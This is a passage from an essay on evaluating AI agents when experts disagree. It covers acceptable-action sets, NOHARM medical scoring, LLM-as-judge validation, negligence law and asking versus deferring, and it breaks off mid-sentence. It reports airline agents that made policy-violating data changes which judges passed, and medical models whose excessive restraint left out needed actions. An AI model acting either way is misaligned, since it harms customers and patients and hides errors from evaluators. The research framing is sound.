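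For standards that are harder to split, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and labeling their scores with it. But experts may not score by the standards they state. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adjusted a small language model to score business proposals as each of nine experts had. Adding the expert's own written criteria to basic background information made the match worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalizing, and a larger model might have made better use of the criteria. Even so, a developer should check each stated standard against that expert's scores before using it as a separate target. C's rule about reminders appears to pass this test, since C said few replies contained one and gave nearly all of them a 2.

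## Scoring a set of acceptable actions

When experts disagree but can each defend their choice, scoring an agent against a single correct answer will penalize some good work. An evaluator can instead give credit for any action in an acceptable set, which contains every action that informed experts would defend in that case. This avoids having to settle every dispute between the experts, but someone still has to decide which actions belong in the set and how much credit each one gets.

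### Valid solutions marked wrong

OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks for agents that operate computers, uses a script to check the state of the computer after each attempt. Many tasks have several valid solutions, and a script whose author thought of only one may fail the others. For example, an agent might install a music player from the software store or by typing a command, and the two methods can leave files in different places.

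In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people regrade two agents' attempts at 361 of these tasks. The scripts passed 55.9 percent of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The paper also scores eight automated graders against both the scripts and the human verdicts, and those results imply that people passed between 65 and 66 percent. For a weaker agent, the pass rate rises from 22.4 percent with the scripts to about 30 percent with human graders.

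Some of the extra successes may come from faulty scripts rather than unusual solutions. Cui and colleagues don't separate the two. Either way, a developer who trained an agent on the scripts' results would teach it to avoid some methods that work. Using the scripts to evaluate other graders also understates those graders' accuracy. The team's AI grader agreed with the scripts on 83.1 percent of Claude's attempts, but with people on 92.9 percent.

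### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the best-known way of building an acceptable set in the 1980s. They wanted to find out how often doctors performed procedures that patients didn't need. Their method resembles the Delphi rounds described earlier, except that the panel meets:

1. The organizers review the evidence and write a list of specific situations and possible actions.
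2. Experts, usually nine of them, privately rate each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that the expected benefits far outweigh the expected harms, a 1 means the reverse, and a 5 means that they roughly balance. The experts ignore cost.
3. The panel meets to discuss the ratings. Members see their own ratings and an anonymous summary of everyone else's.
4. Everyone privately rates the actions again. The moderator doesn't push for a consensus.

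The second ratings determine the verdict. On a panel of nine, there is *disagreement* about an action if at least three members rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. Without disagreement, an action is *appropriate* if its median rating is 7 to 9 and *inappropriate* if its median is 1 to 3. An action is *uncertain* if its median is 4 to 6, or if there is disagreement, whatever the median.

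Suppose nine network engineers consider a router that is dropping live traffic while a backup line is available. The table lists their second ratings from lowest to highest.

| Action | Ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the traffic, then restart | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| Restart at once | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 2 | Inappropriate |
| Wait ten minutes | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | Uncertain |
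| Replace the router tonight | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain (disagreement) |

Waiting and replacing the router both received an uncertain verdict, but for different reasons. Most of the engineers think waiting is a close call, whereas five favor replacing the router and three oppose it. An evaluator should keep the individual ratings, because the verdict alone doesn't show this difference.

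A one-point change in a single rating can also alter the verdict. If the engineer who gave replacement a 3 had given it a 4, only two engineers would have opposed it. The disagreement rule would no longer apply, and replacement would count as appropriate.

Because the panel rates each action separately, it can rate several actions as appropriate in the same case. The evaluator then has to decide whether the agent should take all of them or any one. For example, the agent might need to both move the traffic and notify customers, but could use either of two backup lines.

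### NOHARM's list of 4,249 actions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used the RAND/UCLA scale to evaluate medical advice from AI systems. Its benchmark, NOHARM, is built from 100 real consultations at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a generalist physician wrote to a specialist with a question about a patient. Eight language models generated good and bad recommendations for each case, and a physician, with AI help, merged near-duplicates, leaving 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a group of 29 independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

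The ratings also determine how serious an error is. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. These errors are moderate for ratings of 8 and 2, and mild for 7 and 3. Actions rated from 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm rating.

Under further rules, an agent can recommend either of two equally good antibiotics without penalty. If one is acceptable but inferior and the agent recommends it, the penalty is only the difference between the two drugs' harm levels. An agent also isn't penalized for leaving out a small step if it recommends a larger one that makes the small step unnecessary.

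The first version of the benchmark, from late 2025, gave three main scores:

- *Safety* measures how much harm the agent's errors could do. Mild, moderate and severe errors cost 1, 5 and 25 points, up to a maximum of 25 per case. An agent that made one moderate and two mild errors would have a safety score of 1 − 7/25, or 0.72, for that case.
- *Completeness* is the share of cases in which the agent recommended every action rated above 7.
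- *Restraint* is the share of appropriate actions among the appropriate and uncertain ones that the agent recommended.

Moderately restrained models were the safest. Very restrained models left out important actions, while unrestrained ones recommended too much. A developer who tries to make an agent safer by having it recommend less could therefore make it more dangerous.

In July 2026, a revised version replaced these with a single main score, the severity-weighted F1. It combines precision, the weighted share of the agent's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it recommended:

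F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe errors now have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs an urgent scan (rated 9), a drug (8) and a follow-up call (7), while a second drug would do moderate harm (2). An agent recommends both drugs and the call but omits the scan. Its recommendations total 17 points, 9 of them for appropriate actions, so precision is 0.53. All the appropriate actions together are worth 33 points, so recall is 0.27 and F1 is 0.36. Adding the scan would raise F1 to 0.89, even though the agent would still recommend the harmful drug.

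The heavy penalty for omissions is justified, because more than 80 percent of the severe errors in the revised study were omissions. A list of forbidden actions would have missed them. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. It would never break a prohibition, but it could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the AI systems.

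Scoring against NOHARM's own list can also miss errors. Language models proposed the actions, so the list may lack some that only a specialist would think of. Precision is calculated only from recommendations that match the list, so an agent gets no credit for a good unlisted action and no penalty for a dangerous one. Anyone who builds a similar list should have experts read a sample of the unmatched recommendations, add the important ones to the list, and rescore every agent.

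### What the raters agreed on

According to Wu and colleagues, the three raters were within two points of one another on 95.5 percent of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. Three people picking numbers at random would come that close only about 19 percent of the time.

But the 95.5 percent figure leaves out the uncertain actions, which probably include many of the ones the raters disagreed on most. If three raters give an action 2, 5 and 8, the middle rating is 5, so under the RAND/UCLA rules the action would be uncertain and would not lower the figure.

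How the team built the benchmark probably raised agreement too. They dropped a case if any specialist reviewer rejected it, and they deliberately included irrelevant and harmful actions, some of which any physician would rule out. The 95.5 percent is therefore good evidence that most physicians would recognize the benchmark's severe errors, but poor evidence of how often specialists agree in practice.

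The raters also worked without the discussion and second rating that the full RAND/UCLA method requires. Three raters are less likely than nine to reveal that a substantial minority of specialists would defend an action.

### Comparing AI systems with physicians

The first version of the study compared language models with ten physicians on some of the cases. The best model scored higher than the physicians on safety, and the average model scored higher on completeness. There was no difference in restraint.

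The revised study includes a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Physicians scored modestly higher with access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. Adding all the AI's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced better scores than either achieved separately.

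These results show that AI systems can come closer than generalists to a standard set mostly by specialists. Because the specialists' opinions are the standard, the results don't show whether the systems could outperform the specialists. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect how academic medical centers practice, and the study did not track patient outcomes.

Newer systems have improved on the models tested in the study's first version. The revised study tested 20 language models and four AI products for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering. The four products had the lowest rates of severe error. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that one of them, AMBOSS LiSA, had an F1 score of 86.15 percent and potential for severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases. AMBOSS points out that this was the lowest rate of any system, but the differences among the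 four products were not statistically significant.

In late November 2026, Medscape reported a higher score of 88.6 percent for its Clarus model. The announcement, PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, lists 86.2, 84.5 and 80.0 percent as the best published scores of Medscape's competitors. Phull (2026) writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's product outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no scores.

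All three announcements come from companies selling the products. The public leaderboard is a better basis for comparison because the research network that runs it tests every submitted system itself and reviews the results before publishing them, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. The network also keeps some cases private so it can detect a system that has memorized the public ones.

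High scores on the original cases can also overstate how dependable a system is. The revised benchmark includes 1,000 variants of the cases, in which physicians changed details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

### Giving credit by votes

Medical educators have another way to score questions on which experts differ. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads about a case, considers a possible explanation or action, and then learns a new fact. The question is how much the fact should change the examinee's mind, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the examinee gets credit according to the panel's votes:

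credit = votes for the examinee's answer / votes for the most common answer

Suppose an engineer suspects that a router is failing, then learns that its temperature is normal. Of ten experts, six answer −1 (failure is somewhat less likely), three answer 0 and one answers −2. An examinee gets full credit for −1, half credit for 0 and one-sixth credit for −2.

McCoy and colleagues gave language models script concordance tests in a 2025 benchmark published in *NEJM AI*. The models generally did at least as well as medical students but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians. They were also overconfident, choosing the ends of the scale too often. A script concordance test can detect this overconfidence because test-takers rate how much a piece of evidence matters. A test of final diagnoses would miss it.

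The main criticism is that the scoring treats every difference among the panelists as legitimate, so an examinee can earn credit by making the same mistake as one of the experts. The invented example of a hundred cases shows how much this matters. The table compares three scoring methods, all using the same five practitioners. Under the third method, an action is acceptable if at least two of the five chose it.

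| Agent | Majority label | Credit by votes | Acceptable with two votes | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples like a typical practitioner | 82% | 91.5% | 94% | 77.8% |
| Always follows the majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Is right every time | 85% | 93.75% | 97% | 100% |

Scoring each action by the votes it received narrows the perfect agent's deficit to the majority follower from 15 points to about 6, and accepting any action with at least two votes narrows it to 3. Both methods also make the perfect agent hard to distinguish from an agent that acts like a typical practitioner. The perfect agent is right 22 percentage points more often, but their scores differ by only 2 or 3 points under every scoring method.

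An acceptable set is therefore better at catching bad actions than at recognizing excellent ones. In the three-to-two cases, the two-vote rule accepts both actions, so an agent loses no points however often it picks the wrong one. This is reasonable if both actions are defensible, but in this example outcomes showed that one was a mistake.

### Asking for every defensible answer

Votes are a poor guide to what experts would accept, because people who must choose one answer can't show that they would also accept another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with response-set ratings, in which people select every answer they consider reasonable.

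Suppose ten engineers vote six to four for restarting a router over waiting. In one case, six think that only a restart is defensible and four think that only waiting is. In another, all ten would accept either action, and six happen to pick the restart. The votes are the same, but if an agent waits, six engineers would reject its choice in the first case and none would in the second.

If people answer carefully, the relationship is:

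share choosing restart = share accepting only restart + (share accepting both × chance that they pick restart)

In the first case this is 0.6 + (0 × any chance), and in the second it is 0 + (1 × 0.6). An evaluator who has only the votes can't recover the acceptable set without assuming how people choose between actions they consider equally reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues' full model also allows for mistakes in reporting the set.

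This affects which language model an evaluator chooses as a judge. Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with the most common human answer. A judge might accept the same answers as people do but look inaccurate because it picks a different one when forced to choose. Another might look more accurate than it is because it tends to pick the same answer as people in close cases.

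Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Toxicity may be more open to interpretation than most operational decisions, so the gap could be smaller for those decisions.

A question about acceptable actions would be easy to add to an audit of practitioners. After asking an expert what they would do, the auditor can list the other actions and ask which ones the expert would defend if a colleague had taken them. Courts ask a similar question in professional negligence cases. The auditor should also include a clearly wrong action to identify experts who approve everything.

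An expert's judgment that an action is acceptable is still only an opinion. The school doctors shared a theory about tonsils, so they would probably have defended one another's decisions. The word "informed" in the definition of an acceptable set therefore matters, and the experts should see the relevant evidence before they answer.

### Rated paths for self-driving cars

A list of acceptable actions is harder to write when the action is a path through traffic, since the number of possible paths is unlimited. Researchers often measure how far an agent's planned path is from the one the human driver took. If the driver passed a stopped truck on the left, an agent that sensibly waited behind it would score poorly. An agent that pulled out too late and clipped the truck might score better, because its path was closer to the driver's.

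Waymo's rater feedback score, which the company introduced in 2025 with a set of rare and difficult driving situations, compares an agent's plan for each situation with three possible paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. A plan that stays close enough to one of them receives that path's rating, and the score falls as the plan moves farther from all three. When a truck is ahead, for example, passing it and waiting behind it can both earn high scores. A bad path can earn a low score even if it resembles a good one in most respects.

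The same approach would work for other numerical decisions. For the engineers who would restart a router at 6 a.m. or 10 p.m., an evaluator could rate both quiet times highly, allow an hour on either side, and rate the busy afternoon low. But an agent that chose another quiet time, such as 3 a.m., would lose points unless someone had added that time to the acceptable answers. The rater feedback score has the same weakness, because three paths may not cover every good way to drive.

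### Many routes, but some forbidden steps

An evaluator can also accept different routes by checking only the result. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent can ask its questions in any order. However, this check can miss a bad step. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17 percent of the agents' changes to the data violated policy even though the final database was correct.

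Companies rarely have a correct final database for real customers, so they often use a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent did well. Im compared this method with checking the final database against a correct one, using 2,160 conversations. The model gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but its verdict matched the database check only 56.2 percent of the time.

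In 11 of the conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed data when it should have refused, for example by canceling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed 6 without the document. With it, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

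A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. It checked that the agent made a change if the task called for one and made none otherwise. The rule requires knowing in advance whether the task calls for a change, and it would miss an agent that canceled the wrong reservation when the customer was entitled to cancel another. It works best alongside a broader evaluation.

For a network agent, an evaluator could accept any approach that restores service, then check the log separately for steps that no expert would defend, such as restarting a router before moving its traffic. The evaluator should also check that the agent took the necessary steps, such as warning a hospital served by the router that its connection is about to drop, because omissions can also do harm.

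## How the agent should act when experts legitimately differ

A grader can pass any action in the acceptable set, but the agent has to choose one. Suppose a router shows early signs of failure at 2 p.m. Some good engineers would restart it at once, cutting the customer off for five minutes. Others would wait until night and accept a small risk of a long outage in the meantime. An agent on duty could respond in at least five ways.

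| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take one defensible action | Little time, low stakes, or a step that is easy to undo | The agent settles a question that belonged to the customer |
| Set out the options | High stakes, time to talk, and a choice that depends on the person's values | A long list that nobody can use |
| Ask for the deciding fact or preference | One answer would change the action, and someone can give it in time | Delay, and questions whose answers change nothing |
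| Follow the local practitioner's policy | Several conventions work, and colleagues need to know what to expect | Bad local habits persist |
| Hand over to a person | High stakes, no way back, and someone qualified is free | The case waits, and the result depends on who is on duty |

The agent can also combine these approaches. It might move the traffic to a backup line, which it can undo in seconds, and then ask the customer when to restart. But if the router fails while the agent waits for an answer, the customer gets the long outage without having chosen the risk. An agent that asks or hands over the decision therefore needs a deadline and a default action in case nobody replies.

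Local policy is a good guide to conventions. If every engineer at a site moves traffic to line A first, an agent that uses line B first will confuse the next shift for no benefit. Local policy is a worse guide to how much risk a customer should bear, because it may reflect only practitioners' habits, as it did with the surgeons who kept their operation rates when they moved between towns. It is no guide at all when it falls outside the acceptable set.

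### Bolam, Bolitho and Montgomery

British courts have long had to judge doctors whose colleagues disagree about proper practice. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. *A responsible body of medical men*, an account by the doctors' defense organization MDDUS, describes the conflicting evidence. One psychiatrist called the failure to hold the patient down "foolhardy" and said he always warned patients of the hazards. Several others thought it unnecessary to mention fractures. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

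In 1997, the House of Lords added the condition that a doctor with expert support can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is reasonable or responsible, in a passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The opinion has to withstand logical analysis, and courts rarely find that it doesn't. In *Bolitho*, which concerned a two-year-old with breathing trouble, the Lords found the defense's opinion logical and the doctor won, according to Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence*.

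Both of those rules cover diagnosis and treatment. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) dealt with what a doctor must tell the patient. Mrs. Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician didn't mention this risk, believing that most women who knew about it would ask for a cesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and the baby was seriously injured.

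The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The probability of the risk alone doesn't determine whether it is material. For example, in an Australian case the court discussed, the patient risked blindness in one eye and was already blind in the other. The doctor may stay silent if the patient doesn't want to know, or if telling them would seriously harm their health. The doctor may also act without a discussion when treatment is urgent and the patient can't decide.

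The UK Supreme Court also reasoned that a doctor's willingness to discuss risks doesn't depend on medical knowledge, so applying *Bolam* to these discussions would approve differences in practice that reflect only doctors' attitudes to their patients. It criticized the older view that a doctor need only answer questions, because the patients who know least can't tell what to ask.

*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave that decision back to the medical profession. A cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who later died of a heart condition, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis. Other doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her.

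The UK Supreme Court's press summary gives an example of the rule. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor reasonably considers only four suitable, she must tell the patient about those four but need not mention the other six, even if other responsible doctors would offer some of them. Two doctors can therefore lawfully give the same patient different lists. *Disappointingly clinical*, a journal article on the case, argues that the ruling is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of its progress. The court argued that a wider duty would make doctors describe treatments they thought inappropriate and would overwhelm patients with information.

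### What these rules would require of an agent

Under *Bolam* alone, a grader would pass the agent whether it restarted the router or waited. The rule would also have protected the school doctors who recommended so many tonsillectomies, since many colleagues shared their theory. *Bolitho* might not have protected them, because a judge could have asked why each new group of doctors recommended surgery for the same share of the children whom the last group had cleared.

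An evaluator applying *Bolitho* to an agent needs to test the agent's explanation, because a language model can write a plausible defense of either action. One way is to change the fact the agent cited. If the agent says it waited because the customer is busy in the afternoon, it should be more willing to restart when the same fault occurs at 3 a.m. If it still waits, that probably wasn't its reason.

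*Montgomery* would require the agent to tell the customer about the five-minute cut, the risk of a longer one and the choice between them. A fixed rule, such as mentioning every risk above 1 percent, would not be enough, because the agent needs to know something about the customer. A five-minute cut may be trivial for an office but serious for a clinic that is monitoring patients over the line.

Negligence law is an imperfect analogy because it sets a minimum standard and usually applies it after someone has been harmed, whereas a developer wants an agent that does better than the minimum. In the hundred invented cases, an agent that took the wrong side of every three-to-two split could still defend each choice by citing two of the five practitioners.

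*Bolam* also assumes many doctors with different views, so a patient who dislikes one doctor's approach can try another. A widely used agent would take the same approach with every patient and, under the *McCulloch* rule, present the same four treatments. The argument that doctors shouldn't have to describe treatments they consider inappropriate is weaker for an agent, which has no professional conscience to protect. It could describe the four and add that some doctors would also offer a fifth. The addition should be only a sentence, because the concern about overwhelming patients with information still applies.

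### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI system can reflect people's differing values and views.

*Overton pluralism* means setting out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers creates false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. Their approach also needs long answers, which don't suit an agent that has to take a single action. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models (2026)* describes training a single small model to present several perspectives directly.

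*Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a given perspective, such as a hospital's policy or a patient's stated priorities. An agent risks stereotyping if it infers what a patient wants from the patient's group. It may also appear to follow a policy when it doesn't. *Whose Alignment? (2026)*, a study of organizational decisions, found that models in one domain had similar output accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched an organization's policy. Developers should therefore test the agent on cases where two organizations' policies call for different actions, since ordinary cases may not show which policy it follows.

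*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a population does. If 60 percent of experts would operate and 40 percent would not, the agent recommends surgery 60 percent of the time, at random. This is useful for simulating a survey. Sorensen and colleagues note that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs to be tightly controlled, and recommending treatment is surely such a case.

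Random treatment is hard to defend to the person who receives it. Suppose 60 percent of patients would want an operation if they understood it, and the agent matches that rate by choosing patients at random without asking them. Then 48 percent of patients will get the treatment they didn't want, because 24 percent will miss surgery they wanted and another 24 percent will have surgery they didn't want. Operating on everyone would disappoint 40 percent, and asking each patient would disappoint far fewer. Experts' votes are an even worse guide, because they may not match what patients want.

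An agent that chooses at random between treatments can't give the patient a medical reason for its choice. A doctor can explain why she favors an operation, and the patient can argue with her. This difference weakens the best argument for random treatment, which is that patients' care already depends on who is on call.

### Asking the question that matters

Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change the action. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure this with a quantity called regret:

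regret = the lowest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out. The table applies the formula to the router, with invented losses. The unknown fact is whether the customer is busy this afternoon.

| Action | Loss if quiet | Loss if busy | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart now | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
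| Wait until night | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lowest figure in the last column is 0.2, so an agent that doesn't ask risks losing at least that much. If it could also move the traffic to a backup line and then restart, at a loss of 0.05 either way, the regret would fall to 0.05 and asking would hardly be worth the interruption. The measure ignores how likely the fact is, so an agent that relied on it alone would ask about remote possibilities.

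The benchmark contains 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. Only some of these facts change the best plan, though the others sound just as important. In one task, the requirement that vehicle 1 return by 10:00 affects the best plan, but the requirement that vehicle 2 return by 10:40 does not.

Four models produced first plans that could not be carried out on 58 to 98 percent of the tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 percent of the matching irrelevant ones. Asking more questions was not enough, since GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 per task on one group of larger tasks but learned only 37 percent of the relevant facts.

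The test is stricter than most workplaces because the operator answers only questions about specific things. A helpful colleague who was asked "Is there anything else I should know?" might mention the vehicle, but the operator gives no useful reply. People don't always volunteer information either. When 19 human participants played the operator under the same rule, 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left it out only 7 percent of the time, so developers who test with one will probably overestimate how much help an agent gets from people after a mistake.

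Most of the hidden items were facts about the situation. Preferences are harder to ask for, because a customer who doesn't know how likely a long outage is can't say whether avoiding it is worth five minutes offline. The agent has to explain the options before asking.

### Deciding, asking or handing over

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had language models choose between giving a diagnosis, requesting one more piece of information, and handing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients and showed the models 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the evidence about each, for a total of 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much evidence remained.

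Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence available, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92 percent of the time, while Qwen requested more evidence in half the cases. Some of the difference may come from settings, since GPT ran with reasoning turned off and the others ran with the defaults.

Yang and Wu also compared the question Qwen chose with one picked at random. Qwen diagnosed 68 percent of the patients after its own question and 57 percent after the random one. It diagnosed 44 percent of all patients correctly after its own question and 38 percent after the random one. Neither difference was statistically clear. When Qwen gave a diagnosis, it was right about two-thirds of the time in both cases.

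They then ran Qwen on the same situations with only two options, diagnosing or abstaining. The counts in the second row follow from the changes they report.

| Qwen's options | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Decide, ask or hand over | 78 | 30 | 92 |

When the model could also ask for more information or hand over the case, it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones. Part of the drop in correct diagnoses comes from the test's design. In 25 of the 92 cases without a diagnosis, the model asked for more information when there was none left to give, and the case ended there. In a clinic, someone would have told the model there was nothing more, and it could then have decided.

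The study can't show which model behaved best, because the data contain the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right choice among deciding, asking and handing over. To label that choice, an evaluator has to estimate what each option costs. Handing over is better when

agent's chance of error × harm > person's chance of error × harm + cost of the delay

Suppose an error causes 100 units of harm, and the agent is wrong 20 percent of the time while the available clinician is wrong 12 percent of the time. Handing the decision to the clinician is better if the delay causes less than 8 units of harm. If an error causes 10 units of harm, the delay must cause less than 0.8.

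Disagreement among experts is not enough reason for the agent to hand a case to a person, because that person is one of the experts who disagree. In the hundred cases, the majority was right in 45 of the 60 split cases, while a practitioner picked at random would be right in about 38. An agent that already knew the majority's answer would therefore act correctly in about 7 fewer cases if it handed over all 60. Handing over makes sense if the person can find out something the agent can't, for example by examining the patient, or if the decision needs someone who can be held accountable for it.

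### The same decision for everyone

An agent that picks one defensible action may pick it for a very large number of people. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) measured how much uniformity this could bring. It used an earlier survey in which 137 physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening, aspirin and exercise with two hypothetical patients. Seven models each answered the same survey 137 times, playing physicians of different ages, sexes and types of practice.

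The typical standard deviation of the ratings was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. The models followed physicians in 94 percent of comparisons where physicians largely agreed on whether to give a service priority, but reproduced the division in only 21 percent of those where physicians were divided. In short visits, lifestyle advice on which physicians were divided got priority from 38 percent of them, compared with 8.8 percent of the simulated physicians. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested on medical dilemmas were similarly uniform where physicians disagreed.

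Some of this uniformity is unsurprising, since 137 runs of one model would be expected to vary less than 137 people. But a health service that used one model everywhere would get this same kind of uniformity. The models date from 2025 and there were only two patients, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact figures.

Less variation is partly good. A patient's care would depend less on who was on duty, and much of the variation among physicians may have been noise. Four of the seven models' choices were also worth more years of life per service than the physicians' in three of the four scenarios, partly because the models chose fewer services. But every patient would also get the same set of priorities. Lifestyle advice can add a good deal to life expectancy, and physicians already neglect it. A model that almost never raises it in a short visit would spread that neglect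 to patients whose own doctors would have brought it up.

Uniform agents also make second opinions less useful. If two doctors are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 18 percent of patients, and those patients will know that one of the doctors is wrong. Two copies of an agent that always gives the same answer will never disagree, even if both are wrong.

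The study of radiologists could compare skill only because similar patients had reached doctors who decided differently. If every hospital follows the same agent, researchers will be able to make few such comparisons, and a mistaken policy could last longer because no hospital is doing anything else.

A health service could keep some variation on purpose, by running two defensible policies at different sites or by inviting patients to join a randomized trial. Assigning treatment by chance is easier to defend in a trial, because patients can know about it and refuse, and the results help settle the question. The experts' vote would be a poor guide to how many patients should get each treatment. If outcomes vary equally under both treatments, a trial that splits 1,000 patients nine to one compares the treatments only as precisely as one that splits 360 patients evenly.

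## Judging actions by their outcomes

An evaluator can check whether the router kept working or the patient recovered, instead of asking experts which action was right. In the hundred invented cases, judging by outcomes ranks the perfect agent first, whereas every score based on the practitioners' choices favors the agent that follows the majority.

Judging actions by their outcomes is harder in practice than in the example. There, exactly one action was right in each case, so the result of restarting a router also showed whether waiting would have worked. In real work, both actions might succeed or both might fail, and the log contains only the result of the one taken. Practitioners may also have acted on facts that the log omits, and the recorded result may be a poor measure of what people care about.

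### Defendants who stayed in jail

Judges in New York City decide whether people who have been arrested wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if released. The court finds out whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them. So when the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, the records can't show whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

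The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and jails the riskiest 10. If 7 of those 10 had missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm jails as many people as the strict judge but has three fewer missed court dates. The comparison needs no missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm ranks, and the people it jails can't miss court. But because it covers only people who were released, it can't show whether the algorithm would be right to release people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

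In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by about 42 percent without more missed dates. They had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed something worrying in the courtroom, the people they jailed would be riskier than their records suggest.

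Judges' extra information seems to help less than one might expect. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges tend to respond to noise as if it were useful information. A later bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang), found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did not, so a developer shouldn't assume that practitioners who depart from a formula are always wrong.

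### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates from old logs how a different way of acting would have turned out. The best-known method, importance weighting, gives more weight to cases in which practitioners happened to do what the agent would do. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula, which in words is:

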